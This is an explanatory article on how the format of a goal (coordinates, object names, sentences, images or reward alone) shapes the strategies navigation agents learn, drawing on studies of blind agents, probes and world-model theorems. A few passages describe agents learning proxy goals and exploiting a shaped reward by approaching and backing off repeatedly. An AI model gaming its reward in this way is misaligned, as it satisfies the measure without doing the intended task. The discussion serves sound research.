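# How the Format of a Goal Shapes the Strategy an Agent Learns

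## Five ways to give an agent a goal

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions until a task ends. Many agents learn only one task, such as winning at chess. Others take the goal as an input, so the same network can steer a robot to the kitchen on one run and to the garage on the next. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of a single learner with many goals to Kaelbling (1993). It credits Schaul and colleagues (2015) with the usual modern form, one neural network that accepts any goal from a large set.

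Engineers can give a robot its goal as coordinates, a word, a sentence or a picture, and they tend to pick whichever suits the user. Two robots given different formats can succeed equally often after learning different strategies, and the difference appears when something changes, such as the position of a sofa or the object the user asks for. This difference has several possible causes. The goals may convey different facts about the target, or the same facts in a form that is easier or harder for a network to learn from. The training data may also have let one of the robots do well without using its goal at all.

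### One mug, five goals

Suppose a robot has to reach one particular mug in a house it has never entered.

A goal can be given as coordinates, such as 6 metres ahead and 3 metres to the left of the robot's starting point. The robot does not need to know what a mug is. It has to find free space, get round walls and furniture, and keep track of its own movement, since coordinates are useless if it doesn't know where it is. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, call this a PointGoal task and point out that it is trivial in an empty environment. They judged it beyond the systems of 2018 in realistic, cluttered, unexplored buildings. *ABot-N1* (2026), which presents a general navigation model, has since reported success rates of 95.4% indoors and 92.9% outdoors on such tasks.

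If the robot is given the word "mug" instead, it has to search for one. Anderson and colleagues call this ObjectGoal, and it requires the agent to know what a mug looks like and where people keep them. (Their remaining type, AreaGoal, names a kind of place, such as "kitchen".) Any mug satisfies the word, so a robot that stops at a different mug from the one the user wanted has still followed its instruction.

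"The mug by the sink" narrows the choice. It also requires grounding, which means connecting a phrase to the thing it refers to in the robot's current view. The robot has to find a sink and a mug, then check that the mug is beside the sink. The longer phrase may also make the search easier, because a sink is large and tends to be in a kitchen.

A photograph identifies one particular mug, but the robot has to match the photograph to its own view. The photograph may show the mug from the left, in daylight, from half a metre away, while the robot approaches from the right in the evening. The robot still has to search, unless the background of the photograph shows which room the mug is in.

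The last way is to reward the agent when it reaches the mug, without describing the goal. Over many training runs in other houses, the agent has to work out the goal from what the successful runs had in common. If the mug stood by the sink in every training house, going to the sink earned the same reward as going to the mug, so the agent may have learned to go to the sink. That would be a proxy goal, an aim that coincides with the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere.

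Anderson and colleagues note that the type of goal and the means of specifying it are separate choices. For example, a sentence can describe a point, and a photograph can specify an object. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) applies the scheme to robots that must put a room into a given state. The goal can be specified by geometry (where each object should end up), images, language, or a list of logical conditions such as "plate 1 is on table 1". The agent can also explore the tidy room beforehand and later have to restore it without being given a description.

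*An Efficient and Multi-Modal Navigation System with One-Step World Model* (2026) describes a robot that samples possible routes, predicts the images it would see along them, and scores the predictions against the goal. The scoring method depends on the goal's format. For a photograph, the system measures how similar the predicted images look to it. For a sentence, it uses a model that rates how well an image fits a text, and for coordinates, it estimates depth in the predicted images. The designers chose these methods by hand, whereas a network that learns from examples has to find an equivalent computation by itself and may well learn a different one.

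### Policies with and without a goal input

A policy is the learned function that maps what an agent observes, and its goal if it has one, to actions. The usual notation for a goal-conditioned policy is

π(a | o, g)

which stands for the probability of taking action a, given observation o and goal g. Batra and colleagues write it with the whole history of past observations and actions in place of o, which matters in a house where the robot must remember the rooms it has searched. A reward-only agent has no goal input, and its policy is π(a | o). The notation can mislead, though. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026), on a robot arm that follows instructions, writes the policy without any g, because its o already contains the instruction along with the camera image and the arm's readings of its own position.

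Two common ways to train a policy are reinforcement learning and imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts by trial and error and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. It typically maximizes a discounted sum, in which a reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is a constant no greater than 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at the mug is worth about 0.61 to a robot 50 steps away and 0.37 to one 100 steps away, so shorter routes yield more discounted reward. The agent receives rewards but never sees the rule that produces them. In imitation learning, which doesn't require a reward, the policy learns to reproduce demonstrations, often recordings of a person operating the robot, by predicting the demonstrator's action at each step.

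Goal-conditioned agents can also learn from reward. Colas and colleagues define a goal in reinforcement learning as a pair (z, R), where z is a compact description given to the policy and R is a function that measures whether the agent has achieved the goal. A reward-only agent learns from R but never receives z. In the mug example, both robots might receive the same reward at the same spot, but only the goal-conditioned robot has an input that identifies the spot before it gets there.

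### The facts and their encoding

Goal information means the facts about the target that a goal conveys, and goal encoding means the way those facts enter the network. "Six metres ahead and three to the left" and the pair of numbers (6, 3) carry the same information in different encodings. The policy in *ABot-N1* instead receives different kinds of information in the same medium. Every goal is a sentence, whether it gives a metric offset, an object category, a route, the name of a shop or the description of a person to follow.

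Abel and Ho (2026) make much the same distinction in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, using terms from linguistics. A goal's syntax is its form, and its semantics is its meaning, which they treat as a ranking of possible behaviours. Goals with nearly the same meaning can still differ in how useful they are. For example, "eat out less" and "cook at home more" mean roughly the same thing, but it is easier to start planning from a dish to cook than from all the restaurants to avoid.

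The same problem can arise with rewards. An engineer might speed up learning by giving the robot a small reward for each step towards the mug. Unless the robot also loses reward for steps away from it, it may earn the most reward by approaching, backing off and approaching again. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues that gives the form such bonuses must take to leave the best behaviour unchanged.

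Most experiments that compare goal formats change both the information in the goal and how it is encoded. For example, replacing coordinates with the word "mug" removes the location, adds a category, and turns two numbers into a word. If the robot given coordinates does better, we can't tell which change was responsible. Even a careful design can have this problem. *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) started from about 80,000 demonstrations on a real robot arm, each with a written instruction. A second dataset replaced each instruction with the last camera image of the demonstration, and a third replaced it with a line drawing made from that image. The movements are identical in all three datasets, so they can't explain a difference in performance. But the final image shows exactly where everything ended up, which the instruction did not, and the network needed a different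 architecture to take pictures instead of text.

A network that accepts every format removes the architectural difference, but it may not use every goal equally. For example, the navigation model OmniVLA takes a target position, an image, a sentence or a combination of these. When *Less Is More* (2026) tested it with target positions alone, the robot mostly drove forward and the goal did little more than adjust its steering.

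### Exact states and loose constraints

Batra and colleagues give a compact way to think about how much a goal specifies. They write the goal as g = φ(s₀, S\*), where s₀ is the starting state and S\* is the set of end states the experimenter would accept. The function φ is whatever procedure turns those states into something the agent can receive, such as measuring a position, writing a sentence or taking a photograph. The agent receives only g, while the experimenter can score the result against S\*.

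A goal is underspecified when it also fits states outside S\*. "Mug" is underspecified if only one mug will do. Sundaresan and colleagues use the example of laying a table. An instruction to put the utensils, the napkin and the plate on the table doesn't specify where the fork goes, and specifying this in words takes a phrase like "2cm to the right of the plate". Goal images have the opposite problem of ruling out states the user would happily accept. A photograph of the mug also records the newspaper next to it and the light from the window, and a policy that tries to reproduce all of this has an overspecified goal. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022) gives the example of an agent whose goal image includes the colour of the sky, which no action can change.

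Results from Sundaresan and colleagues give a partial measure of how much a photograph's surplus detail hurts performance. With distracting objects on the counter, human raters scored the sketch-driven robot arm 1.63 times as high as the photograph-driven one for placing things correctly, and 1.5 times as high for doing the right task. That fits the idea that a drawing helps by leaving things out. But they trained the sketch policy on a mixture of drawings, edge maps and full photographs, and that variety may also have helped. Pictures also don't always specify a goal more precisely than other formats. Batra and colleagues point out that an object outside the frame of a goal image could be anywhere.

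Colas and colleagues treat every goal as a set of constraints on the states the agent should reach. An image can specify a single state, coordinates specify a region, and a phrase such as "find a red object or a wooden one" allows many outcomes. This makes scores hard to compare across formats. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) chose not to test their language-driven agent against agents that pursue exact states, because they concluded that the two kinds of agent do not tackle the same problem. Their simulator fills each scene with random objects, so a goal state with dogs and lions in set positions is unreachable in a scene of three red cats, whereas "grow any plant" only requires that some plant get bigger. Similarly, an 80% success rate at finding any mug is not equivalent to an 80% success rate at finding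 the one in the photograph.

### Success rate and SPL

The success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent completes the task. Anderson and colleagues recommend that the agent end each attempt with a DONE action and that the evaluator judge the agent's position at that moment. Otherwise, a robot that passed the mug by chance would score the same as one that recognized it. By default, the robot must stop within twice its body width of the target. This distance should be measured along the shortest walkable path, since a mug 20 centimetres away may be behind a wall.

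They also introduced SPL, success weighted by path length, which penalizes detours:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of attempts. For attempt i, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the length of the route the agent took. Say the mug is 10 metres away in each of four attempts. The robot drives straight there once (a score of 1), travels 12.5 metres once (0.8), wanders for 20 metres once (0.5), and stops at the wrong mug once (0). Its success rate is 75% and its SPL is 2.3 / 4, or 0.575.

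SPL combines failing to reach the goal and taking an inefficient route into one number. An agent that succeeds half the time, always by the shortest route, scores 0.5, and so does an agent that always succeeds but takes routes twice as long as necessary. These agents have very different strategies, so SPL is best read alongside the success rate.

### Shortcuts and probes

Neither score shows how the agent chose its target. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data by using a cue other than the intended one, and fails when the two cues no longer agree. If the demonstrations in one kitchen always end at the blue mug, the policy can predict the movement from the sight of the kitchen and score perfectly there without using the instruction. Once the scene is known, the instruction can add at most as much information about the action as the scene leaves uncertain about the instruction.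 A test can separate the cues by asking for the red mug in the same kitchen and checking where the robot goes.

Another approach is to look inside the network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe as a small model that learns to predict some property from the internal activity of a trained network. One could record a robot's network activity on thousands of runs, label each run with the object in the instruction, and train a probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new runs, the activity contains information about the object. Failure is harder to interpret, because the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

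Finding information with a probe does not show that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. A network takes three numbers i, j and k, and its three internal units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. For the input 2, 3, 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit can read i + j without error, but the output would still be 9 if that 5 were replaced with any other number.

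Trained networks also contain information they don't use. Belinkov describes experiments in which he and two colleagues trained networks on sentences in which one property never varied, so learning it could not help with the task. Probes could often still recover the property afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, then testing these with interventions that change the network's internal activity and measure the effect on its output.

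Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, intervened in this way on a language model that answered true-or-false questions. They split its activity into thousands of features and found which ones a truth probe relied on and which ones the model's answer was sensitive to. Removing features on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the questions and tested on the other, the gap was narrower, at 12% against 8.5%. So the features a probe relies on most sometimes affect the answer, but they are a poor guide to what drives it.

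For goals, the most direct evidence combines both methods. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept a simulated scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object within the robot's reach. Four robot policies still went for the originally named object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. In the policies they probed, the newly named object could still be read from the internal activity.

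## An agent given only coordinates and no sight

Coordinates specify where an agent should go but not what lies on the way. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with little information besides coordinates. It had no camera, touch sensor or floor plan, and it had to cross houses it had never entered. They wanted to know whether it would still build a map in its memory, meaning any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts.

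### Inputs, memory and reward

The agent is a simulated cylinder, 20 centimetres wide and 1.5 metres tall, inside 3D scans of real houses. At each step it moves forward 25 centimetres, turns 10 degrees left or right, or stops, and it has 2,000 steps to reach the goal. The goal is a fixed point in a coordinate system whose origin is the agent's starting point and whose axes are set by the direction it faces there. The agent also receives its exact position and heading in that system. It can always work out the distance and direction to the goal, but not whether there is a wall in between.

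The agent also receives two smaller inputs, its previous action and its distance to the goal, which is capped at half a metre. Wijmans and colleagues added the distance because the agent did not learn to stop reliably without it.

All of this goes into an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network with nothing spatial in its design. The LSTM carries 3,072 numbers from one step to the next, updating them each time. These numbers are the agent's only memory, and they start at zero in every attempt.

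Stopping within 20 centimetres of the goal earns a reward of 2.5. For every other step, the reward is

r = −Δd − 0.001

where Δd is the change in the length of the shortest walkable route to the goal. A step that shortens the route by 25 centimetres earns 0.249, and a step that lengthens it by as much costs 0.251, so the agent gains nothing by approaching and backing off. Because d follows the walkable route, the reward does carry some information about walls. An agent that heads straight for a goal behind a long wall may lose reward while getting closer to it as the crow flies. But this information is available only in training, and the agent receives no reward during tests.

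The agent trained for about 2 billion steps in 483 houses. The test consisted of 1,008 attempts in 18 other houses, with goals 1.2 to 30 metres away. In each attempt, the shortest route was at least 10% longer than the straight line to the goal, so the agent always had to go around something.

The blind agent reached the goal in 95.1% of attempts, with an SPL of 62.9 (on a scale of 0 to 100). For comparison, Wijmans and colleagues cite an agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of houses, that succeeded in 94.0% of attempts with an SPL of 83.0. Blindness seems to have made the agent less efficient but hardly reduced its success rate.

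A simple rule also solves the task without sight. A "Bug" algorithm heads for the goal until it hits a wall, then follows the wall until it can get past. Its main difficulty is choosing whether to turn left or right at the wall, so Wijmans and colleagues tested an idealized version that is always told the better direction. It reached every goal, but its SPL was only 46. The blind agent took much shorter routes, even though it wasn't told which way to turn.

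### The same coordinates, fixed to one house

The blind agent follows walls and spends most of each attempt close to one, even though its reward favours direct routes. Wijmans and colleagues suggest this is because the agent can only find walls by bumping into them, and because every house is effectively new to it, including the ones it trained in.

The coordinate system keeps the training houses unfamiliar to the agent. Each attempt begins at a random spot, facing a random direction, and the coordinates are measured relative to that start. The point (6, 3) may be in the kitchen on one attempt and in a bedroom on the next. Without sight, the agent can't tell which, so it can't link what it learned about a house to particular coordinates.

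To test this explanation, Wijmans and colleagues trained the same network in a single house, with coordinates fixed to the house. The coordinates (6, 3) therefore always referred to the same spot, whether they gave the goal or the agent's own position. They ran this experiment separately in three houses. The agents learned the shortest routes, with an average SPL of 99 in training, and did not follow walls. They succeeded in 100% of attempts in the house they had trained in and 0% in new houses.

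In this setting, the agent's position, heading and goal are enough to determine the best action, so a network can learn what amounts to a lookup table and doesn't need to remember anything from earlier in the attempt. If the coordinates instead start afresh in each attempt, a lookup table would fail even in training, because the same inputs require different actions in different attempts, and the agent can work out which action is right only from its recent experience.

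Both agents received their goal as coordinates, but one learned to explore and the other to recall routes. Although the format looks identical, the goal information differs because the coordinates use different frames of reference. Coordinates measured from the start give a distance and a direction, while those measured from a fixed point in a familiar house also give the positions of the agent and the goal relative to every wall.

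The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the coordinate frame, because the number of houses changed too. Wijmans and colleagues don't report results for house-based coordinates in 483 houses, where (6, 3) would again mean many different places, or for start-based coordinates in one house, where the agent might have learned to recognize its location from its first few collisions. The fixed frame was probably necessary for memorizing routes, since a lookup table needs stable coordinates, but it may not have been sufficient.

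### What the blind agent remembers

To follow a wall without a touch sensor, the agent needs another way to detect collisions, and it could do this by noticing that it tried to move forward but its position barely changed. Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear probe to read from the agent's memory whether its last action had caused a collision. The probe was right 98% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and still reached 96% using only ten of the 3,072 numbers that make up the memory. Those ten can also be used to distinguish turns from successful forward moves.

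Two successive position readings and the action between them already reveal a collision, so this result is less surprising than it sounds. To find out whether the agent steers by those ten numbers, one would have to disable them. Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) did something similar in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, where they masked individual hidden units in sighted agents and saw dramatic changes in behaviour.

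Limiting the agent's memory tests more directly whether the agent uses it. Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt the memory at every step from only the last k observations. With k = 1 the agent almost never succeeded, although it still knew its own position and the goal's. Performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000 steps, during which the agent travels 89 metres on average. This test is somewhat unfair to an agent trained with unlimited memory, so they also trained agents with a fixed limit. These did better than the original agent at the same limit, but even 256 steps, the longest limit they could feasibly train, was not enough to match unlimited memory.

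The agent could be using this long memory for a map or for something simpler, such as a list of its recent moves. To find out which, Wijmans and colleagues borrowed an idea from a 1973 study by Emil Menzel, in which a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it hidden food. Once released, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the person's path. In the AI version, one blind agent (the donor) travels from a start S to a target T. A second blind agent (the recipient) then begins at S with the donor's final memory and has to reach T. The recipient has the same design but trains separately to use donated memories. The test houses are new to both.

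The recipient's SPL was 85.0, compared with the donor's 62.9. Part of this gain comes from the scoring, because the recipient did not attempt the 5% of cases in which the donor had failed. Excluding those cases raises the donor's score to about 66. A better comparison is with recipients that started with an empty memory, or with the memory of an untrained network that had been moved along the donor's path. Recipients given the donor's memory scored 13 points higher on SPL and 4 points higher on success than either group. Since the untrained network had received the same observations as the donor, the advantage must come from how the donor learned to store them.

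The recipient did equally well going from T back to S, which a list of moves would not obviously allow. Much of its advantage came from skipping the donor's detours. Wijmans and colleagues labelled a sample of 216 attempts by hand and found that 62% contained at least one loop out and back, with the loops averaging 101 steps. The recipient also crossed some floor that the donor had not. When the donor had been less efficient than average, the recipient's path was on average 32 centimetres from the nearest point on the donor's, or 55 centimetres on the return trip. These distances are only one or two steps, which suggests that the recipient cut corners more than it found new routes through the house.

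Even with its position readings switched off, a recipient could often complete trips of up to 5 metres, using the donated memory and its own previous actions.

Wijmans and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the floor plan from the agent's final memory. They trained a decoder network to predict which places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path were walkable. They scored its predictions by intersection over union, which is the area that both the predicted and true maps assign to a feature, divided by the area that at least one of them does. Predictions from the trained agent's memory scored 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for an untrained agent's. The predicted maps often included walls the agent had never touched, such as the far side of a corridor. Some of that must come from the decoder, which had learned what houses usually look like. The memory therefore contains useful information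 about the layout, but not a complete plan.

The memory is also selective. Another set of networks used it to predict where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. At 100 steps back, their average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for networks given the memory of an unrelated attempt. They predicted positions on a detour less accurately than those on the rest of the route. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent keeps what matters for reaching its goal. That is plausible, but they did not send agents along the same path towards different goals, so they have not shown that a different goal would change what the agent stores.

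### Coordinates with sight

A sighted agent with the same kind of goal should also have a map if coordinates are enough to produce one. Wijmans and colleagues repeated the floor-plan test on an agent with a depth camera, and the results were mixed. The trained agent's memory scored slightly lower than an untrained agent's on intersection over union (40.1% against 42.9%), but higher on a measure that gives walkable and blocked areas equal weight (61.8% against 53.1%). They could not repeat the memory transplant because the sighted agent's routes were already too close to optimal for a recipient to improve on.

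The researchers suspect that an agent builds a map only when training leaves no easier solution. An agent that can see the next doorway has less need to keep track of its own position. It might still keep a sparser record, such as which rooms connect, but this decoder was not designed to find one.

Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, got a clearer result from a physical robot that could see and received its goal as coordinates relative to its starting point. Over 262 runs in a real environment, they decoded a map from the robot's memory, though it covered only the nearby floor. They also found evidence of plans over short distances, but not of correct plans for the whole route.

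Janny and colleagues also link the robot's problems near the end of its route to the frame of reference, since the goal's coordinates stay fixed relative to the start. To work out where the goal is now, the robot has to combine those coordinates with an estimate of its own movement, and a half-metre error matters much more when the goal is one metre away than when it is twenty. Wijmans and colleagues avoided the estimation problem by giving their agent perfect position readings, but it still needed the extra distance input to stop reliably.

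### Whether general agents must have a world model

The experiments so far concern particular agents. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, anyone who can observe how an agent responds to different goals can reconstruct how its environment works. The paper defines a world model as the transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A floor plan, by contrast, describes the current state of the world but doesn't predict what an action will do.

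The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions. Its rules must not change over time, and the agent must observe the state fully. The agent must also be deterministic and handle goals with several steps, such as "reach the door, then the sink", as well as choices between such sequences. Its chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for goals of up to n steps. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

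|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof infers a probability from the agent's choices between two alternatives. Suppose each push opens a door with probability 0.7. The agent can turn left and try to open the door at most k times in ten pushes, or turn right and try to open it more than k times. Its first turn shows which outcome it considers more likely. At k = 6, a perfect agent turns right, because "more than 6" has a 65% chance. At k = 7, it turns left, because "at most 7" has a 62% chance. The switch between k = 6 and k = 7 shows that the probability is near 0.7. For an agent with δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error to 0.22 when n = 11 and to 0.07 when n = 101.

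Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The proof holds whether the network receives the goal as a formula, a sentence or a list of numbers, but it depends on the range of goals the agent can achieve. Richens and colleagues prove that if goals concern only the next state, even a perfect agent's choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Where the theorem applies, it shows that the policy contains information about these probabilities, but not whether the agent uses it to plan.

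The blind agent does not meet these conditions because it cannot observe the walls and its goals have a single step ("eventually be at this point"). With n = 1, the formula puts no limit on the error. The agent trained in one house with fixed coordinates comes closer to meeting the conditions, since its inputs include its exact position. To take the shortest route between arbitrary points, its policy must reflect where the walls are. It may therefore hold a kind of map in its learned weights, whereas the other blind agent has to build one in memory during each attempt.

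Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that see only part of the state, provided δ is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals in the proof have no deadline and the agent can eventually reach the necessary states by moving at random. It only needs to know which alternative is more likely before it sets off. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick, as the blind agent does.

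The extension also requires goals about the true state of the world. If goals are only about what the agent observes, a perfect agent may not need to know the transition probabilities. In a world where every state looks the same, for instance, a goal such as "see this view" can be satisfied anywhere, whatever the agent's actions do. The kind of goal could therefore affect what an agent has to learn, because coordinates refer to a place, while a photograph can be satisfied by any place that looks right. Cifuentes leaves open how much of the world an agent must know to achieve goals about what it observes.

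### Maps in agents with other kinds of goal

A language model allows a different test, because its goal can be part of a written map. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text grid that marked the model's position, the walls and the goal square. The model reasoned in writing and then chose one move at a time. The researchers trained probes to predict what was in a given square from the model's internal activity and the square's position.

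A probe with a hidden layer correctly identified up to 75.7% of squares on 11 by 11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps usually marked the correct squares for the agent and the goal, but they also marked neighbouring squares and showed walls poorly. After the model had reasoned about its move, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while the model's next move became easier to decode.

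On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one, which suggests that some of the mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid. However, Arghal and colleagues could not establish that the model uses this map. The model's moves did not change when they altered the activity one layer at a time at the positions from which they had decoded the map. Altering the activity had an effect only when they changed all layers together, either at the grid's text or just before the answer.

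This is weaker evidence of map-building than the blind agent provides, because the model had the whole grid in its prompt and only had to retain it, while the blind agent had to discover the layout by moving through it. Arghal and colleagues also did not compare the marked square with another way of specifying the goal, such as a pair of coordinates without a map.

Agents that learn from reward without a specified destination can develop spatial memory too. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained recurrent agents to survive in simulated arenas of 96 by 96 squares, of which they could see only 9 by 11 at a time. The reward depended on health, food, water and energy. In new arenas, the agents first explored widely and then returned to remembered food patches by direct routes. In large arenas, though not in small ones, agents trained on reward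 alone performed worse than agents that also had to predict their own position during training.

In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Jin and Jia (2025) trained a recurrent agent in randomly generated mazes with sparse rewards and no such extra objective. The agent's internal activity corresponded closely to its movements through the maze, and disturbing the most informative parts of that activity made it navigate much worse.

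## Coordinates and object names compared in the same network

The agents described so far differ in too many ways for anyone to attribute a difference in memory to the goal. Dwivedi and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained the same simple network design on two tasks in the same simulated rooms, then looked for the same kinds of facts in each network's memory. One task gave the goal as the distance and direction to a point, and the other gave it as the name of an object, such as a bowl.

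### One design and two tasks

In each agent, an image network processes the camera view and a smaller component processes the goal. Both feed a recurrent layer of 512 units, which serves as the agent's memory and determines its next action. Dwivedi and colleagues used two image networks: ResNet18, which was already trained to classify photographs and stayed fixed, and a small five-layer network trained along with the rest of the agent. They trained one agent for each combination of image network and task, and with two tasks this made four agents. Each had an untrained counterpart with random weights in its memory layer.

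The coordinate agents received the goal's updated distance and direction at every step, so they didn't have to work out its position from their own movements.

A skilled agent rarely bumps into things or retraces its steps, so its own runs contain few examples of these events for a probe to learn from. The researchers therefore had a person steer through the rooms, colliding with furniture and revisiting places on purpose. They recorded 59 routes for training the probes and 42 for testing them, each about 470 to 480 steps long. All eight networks then had to follow these routes, regardless of the actions they would have selected, so differences in their memories can't come from different paths. However, the routes may have put the agents in situations they would normally avoid.

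The probes were gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Unlike a linear probe, they can detect a fact that depends on several units in combination. Each probe predicted one fact, such as whether the target was visible, whether the agent could reach a nearby spot in a given direction, or whether it had been in its current location before.

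Dwivedi and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, to rank the units by their importance to a probe. Suppose a probe uses two units, A and B. Its estimate of the chance that the target is visible is 50% with neither unit, 80% with A alone, 70% with B alone, and 90% with both. Adding A first raises the estimate by 30 points and adding it second raises it by 20, so A's Shapley value is the average, 25 points. B's is 15, and the two values add up to the full rise of 40. With 512 units, the average covers every possible order of adding them.

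To test whether the agents used these units, the researchers removed highly ranked ones by fixing each at its average activity, then measured how well the agents performed.

### What the probes found

The object-name agent with ResNet18 had learned to represent whether its target was visible, which places it had visited, and whether the space ahead was free. The probe's predictions of free space had a correlation of 0.45 with the truth for the space directly ahead and got worse for directions further behind the agent. The probes did worse on the untrained networks and on the object-name agent with the small image network. The probes showed little sign that the agent kept track of its distance from its starting point.

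The probes could read the distance and direction to the target from the coordinate agents, but also from the untrained networks, since the input contains both. Only the trained agents represented their distance from the start, which Dwivedi and colleagues interpret as a measure of progress. That interpretation is doubtful, because the unit that mattered most to that probe hardly changed during an attempt, and two of the top 20 units also ranked highly for distance to the target. The probe may have estimated progress from the target distance instead of finding a separate record of it. The probes could not read visited places from the coordinate agents' memories.

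In the coordinate task, probes could predict reachable space in every direction, even from untrained networks. When the researchers replaced the coordinates with noise, the probes could mainly predict the space in view. When they blacked out the images instead, the space behind the agent became the easiest to predict. This is probably because a change in the distance to the target shows that the agent has just moved, so the spot it came from must be free. A probe can therefore succeed here even if the agent has learned nothing about obstacles.

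### What happened when units were removed

In the object-name agent with ResNet18, removing the 10 units most relevant to target visibility lowered SPL far more than removing 50 random units. The success rate began to fall only when more of these units were removed, so at first the agent still found its target but took longer. Removing the units for reachable space lowered SPL less and slightly increased the success rate. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that the agent explored more.

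They did the same to a coordinate agent, but used the one with the small image network. Removing 50 reachability units had almost no effect, which supports their conclusion that coordinate agents rely less on vision. Removing the 50 units most relevant to distance from the start reduced the agent's success rate almost to zero. Six of these units were also among the top 50 for distance to the target, and removing only those six also caused a drastic drop.

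The researchers conclude that target information occupies about 50 of the 512 units in the object-name agent and 5 in the coordinate agent, although they removed 6 from the latter. These counts are hard to compare, because the agents had different image networks and "target information" meant visibility in one and distance in the other. The coordinate agent also depends on many units besides those 5. When the researchers removed half of the units that seemed irrelevant to anything they had probed for, its success rate fell from 87.9% to 57.8%. The same test lowered the object-name agent's success rate only from 45.5% to 41.9%.

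### Which differences could come from the goal's information

With ResNet18, the object-name agent succeeded in 45.8% of attempts and the coordinate agent in 92.5%. This gap could affect the probe results, because earlier, less successful versions of the object-name agent represented target visibility, reachable space and visited places less clearly than later ones. But the gap probably doesn't explain why the coordinate agent represented visited places less clearly than the object-name agent. If skill had the same effect in both tasks, the coordinate agent should have represented them more clearly.

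The information in the goal is a better explanation for the differences in strategy. An agent given only a name has to search, which is easier if it remembers where it has already looked. An agent that receives the direction at every step can head that way and go around obstacles, especially within a single room. These differences could arise from the goal information alone, however the network receives it.

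Experiments without vision support the same conclusion. In *Habitat-Web*, Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues (2022) trained an object-name agent without visual input, and it never succeeded. The blind coordinate agent, by contrast, almost always reached its goal. The two studies used different training methods, but an agent that can't see can't recognize a chair, however it is trained.

But goal information doesn't determine the strategy by itself. The object-name agent with the small image network received the same names but succeeded in only 12.4% of attempts, and the probes found much less information in its memory. An agent seems to need good enough vision before it can learn to search.

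The difference in the number of target units might instead come from the encoding. The coordinate agent receives the distance as a number, while the object-name agent has to work out from an image whether its target is visible. Training an object-name agent that also receives the direction to the object could separate these causes. If this agent kept no record of visited places, the original agent probably kept one because it lacked the direction. Dwivedi and colleagues did not train such an agent.

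### How agents search for a named object

An agent given only an object's name can search in many ways, and the training data strongly affects which one it learns. Ramrakhya and colleagues had people use a web browser to steer a virtual robot through scans of real houses, following instructions such as "Find and go to chair". They collected 80,000 of these demonstrations and, for comparison, generated 114,000 shortest paths to the same kinds of target. The human routes averaged 243 steps and the shortest paths averaged 67, because the planner was given the target's location and didn't have to search.

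They then trained the same network to imitate each kind of route, using 35,000 of the human demonstrations so that both training sets had a similar total number of steps. In new houses, the agent that imitated people succeeded in 31.6% of attempts, while the one that imitated shortest paths succeeded in 4.4%. Training on 70,000 human demonstrations raised success to 35.4%, slightly above the 34.6% achieved by an earlier agent trained with reinforcement learning. People succeeded in 93.7% of attempts.

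Ramrakhya and colleagues also measured how the agents searched. They counted a "peek" when an agent went back to the previous room after about 10 steps in a new one, and a "beeline" when it took 10 forward steps in a row shortly before reaching the goal. They called a search exhaustive if the agent saw at least 75% of the house's floor area.

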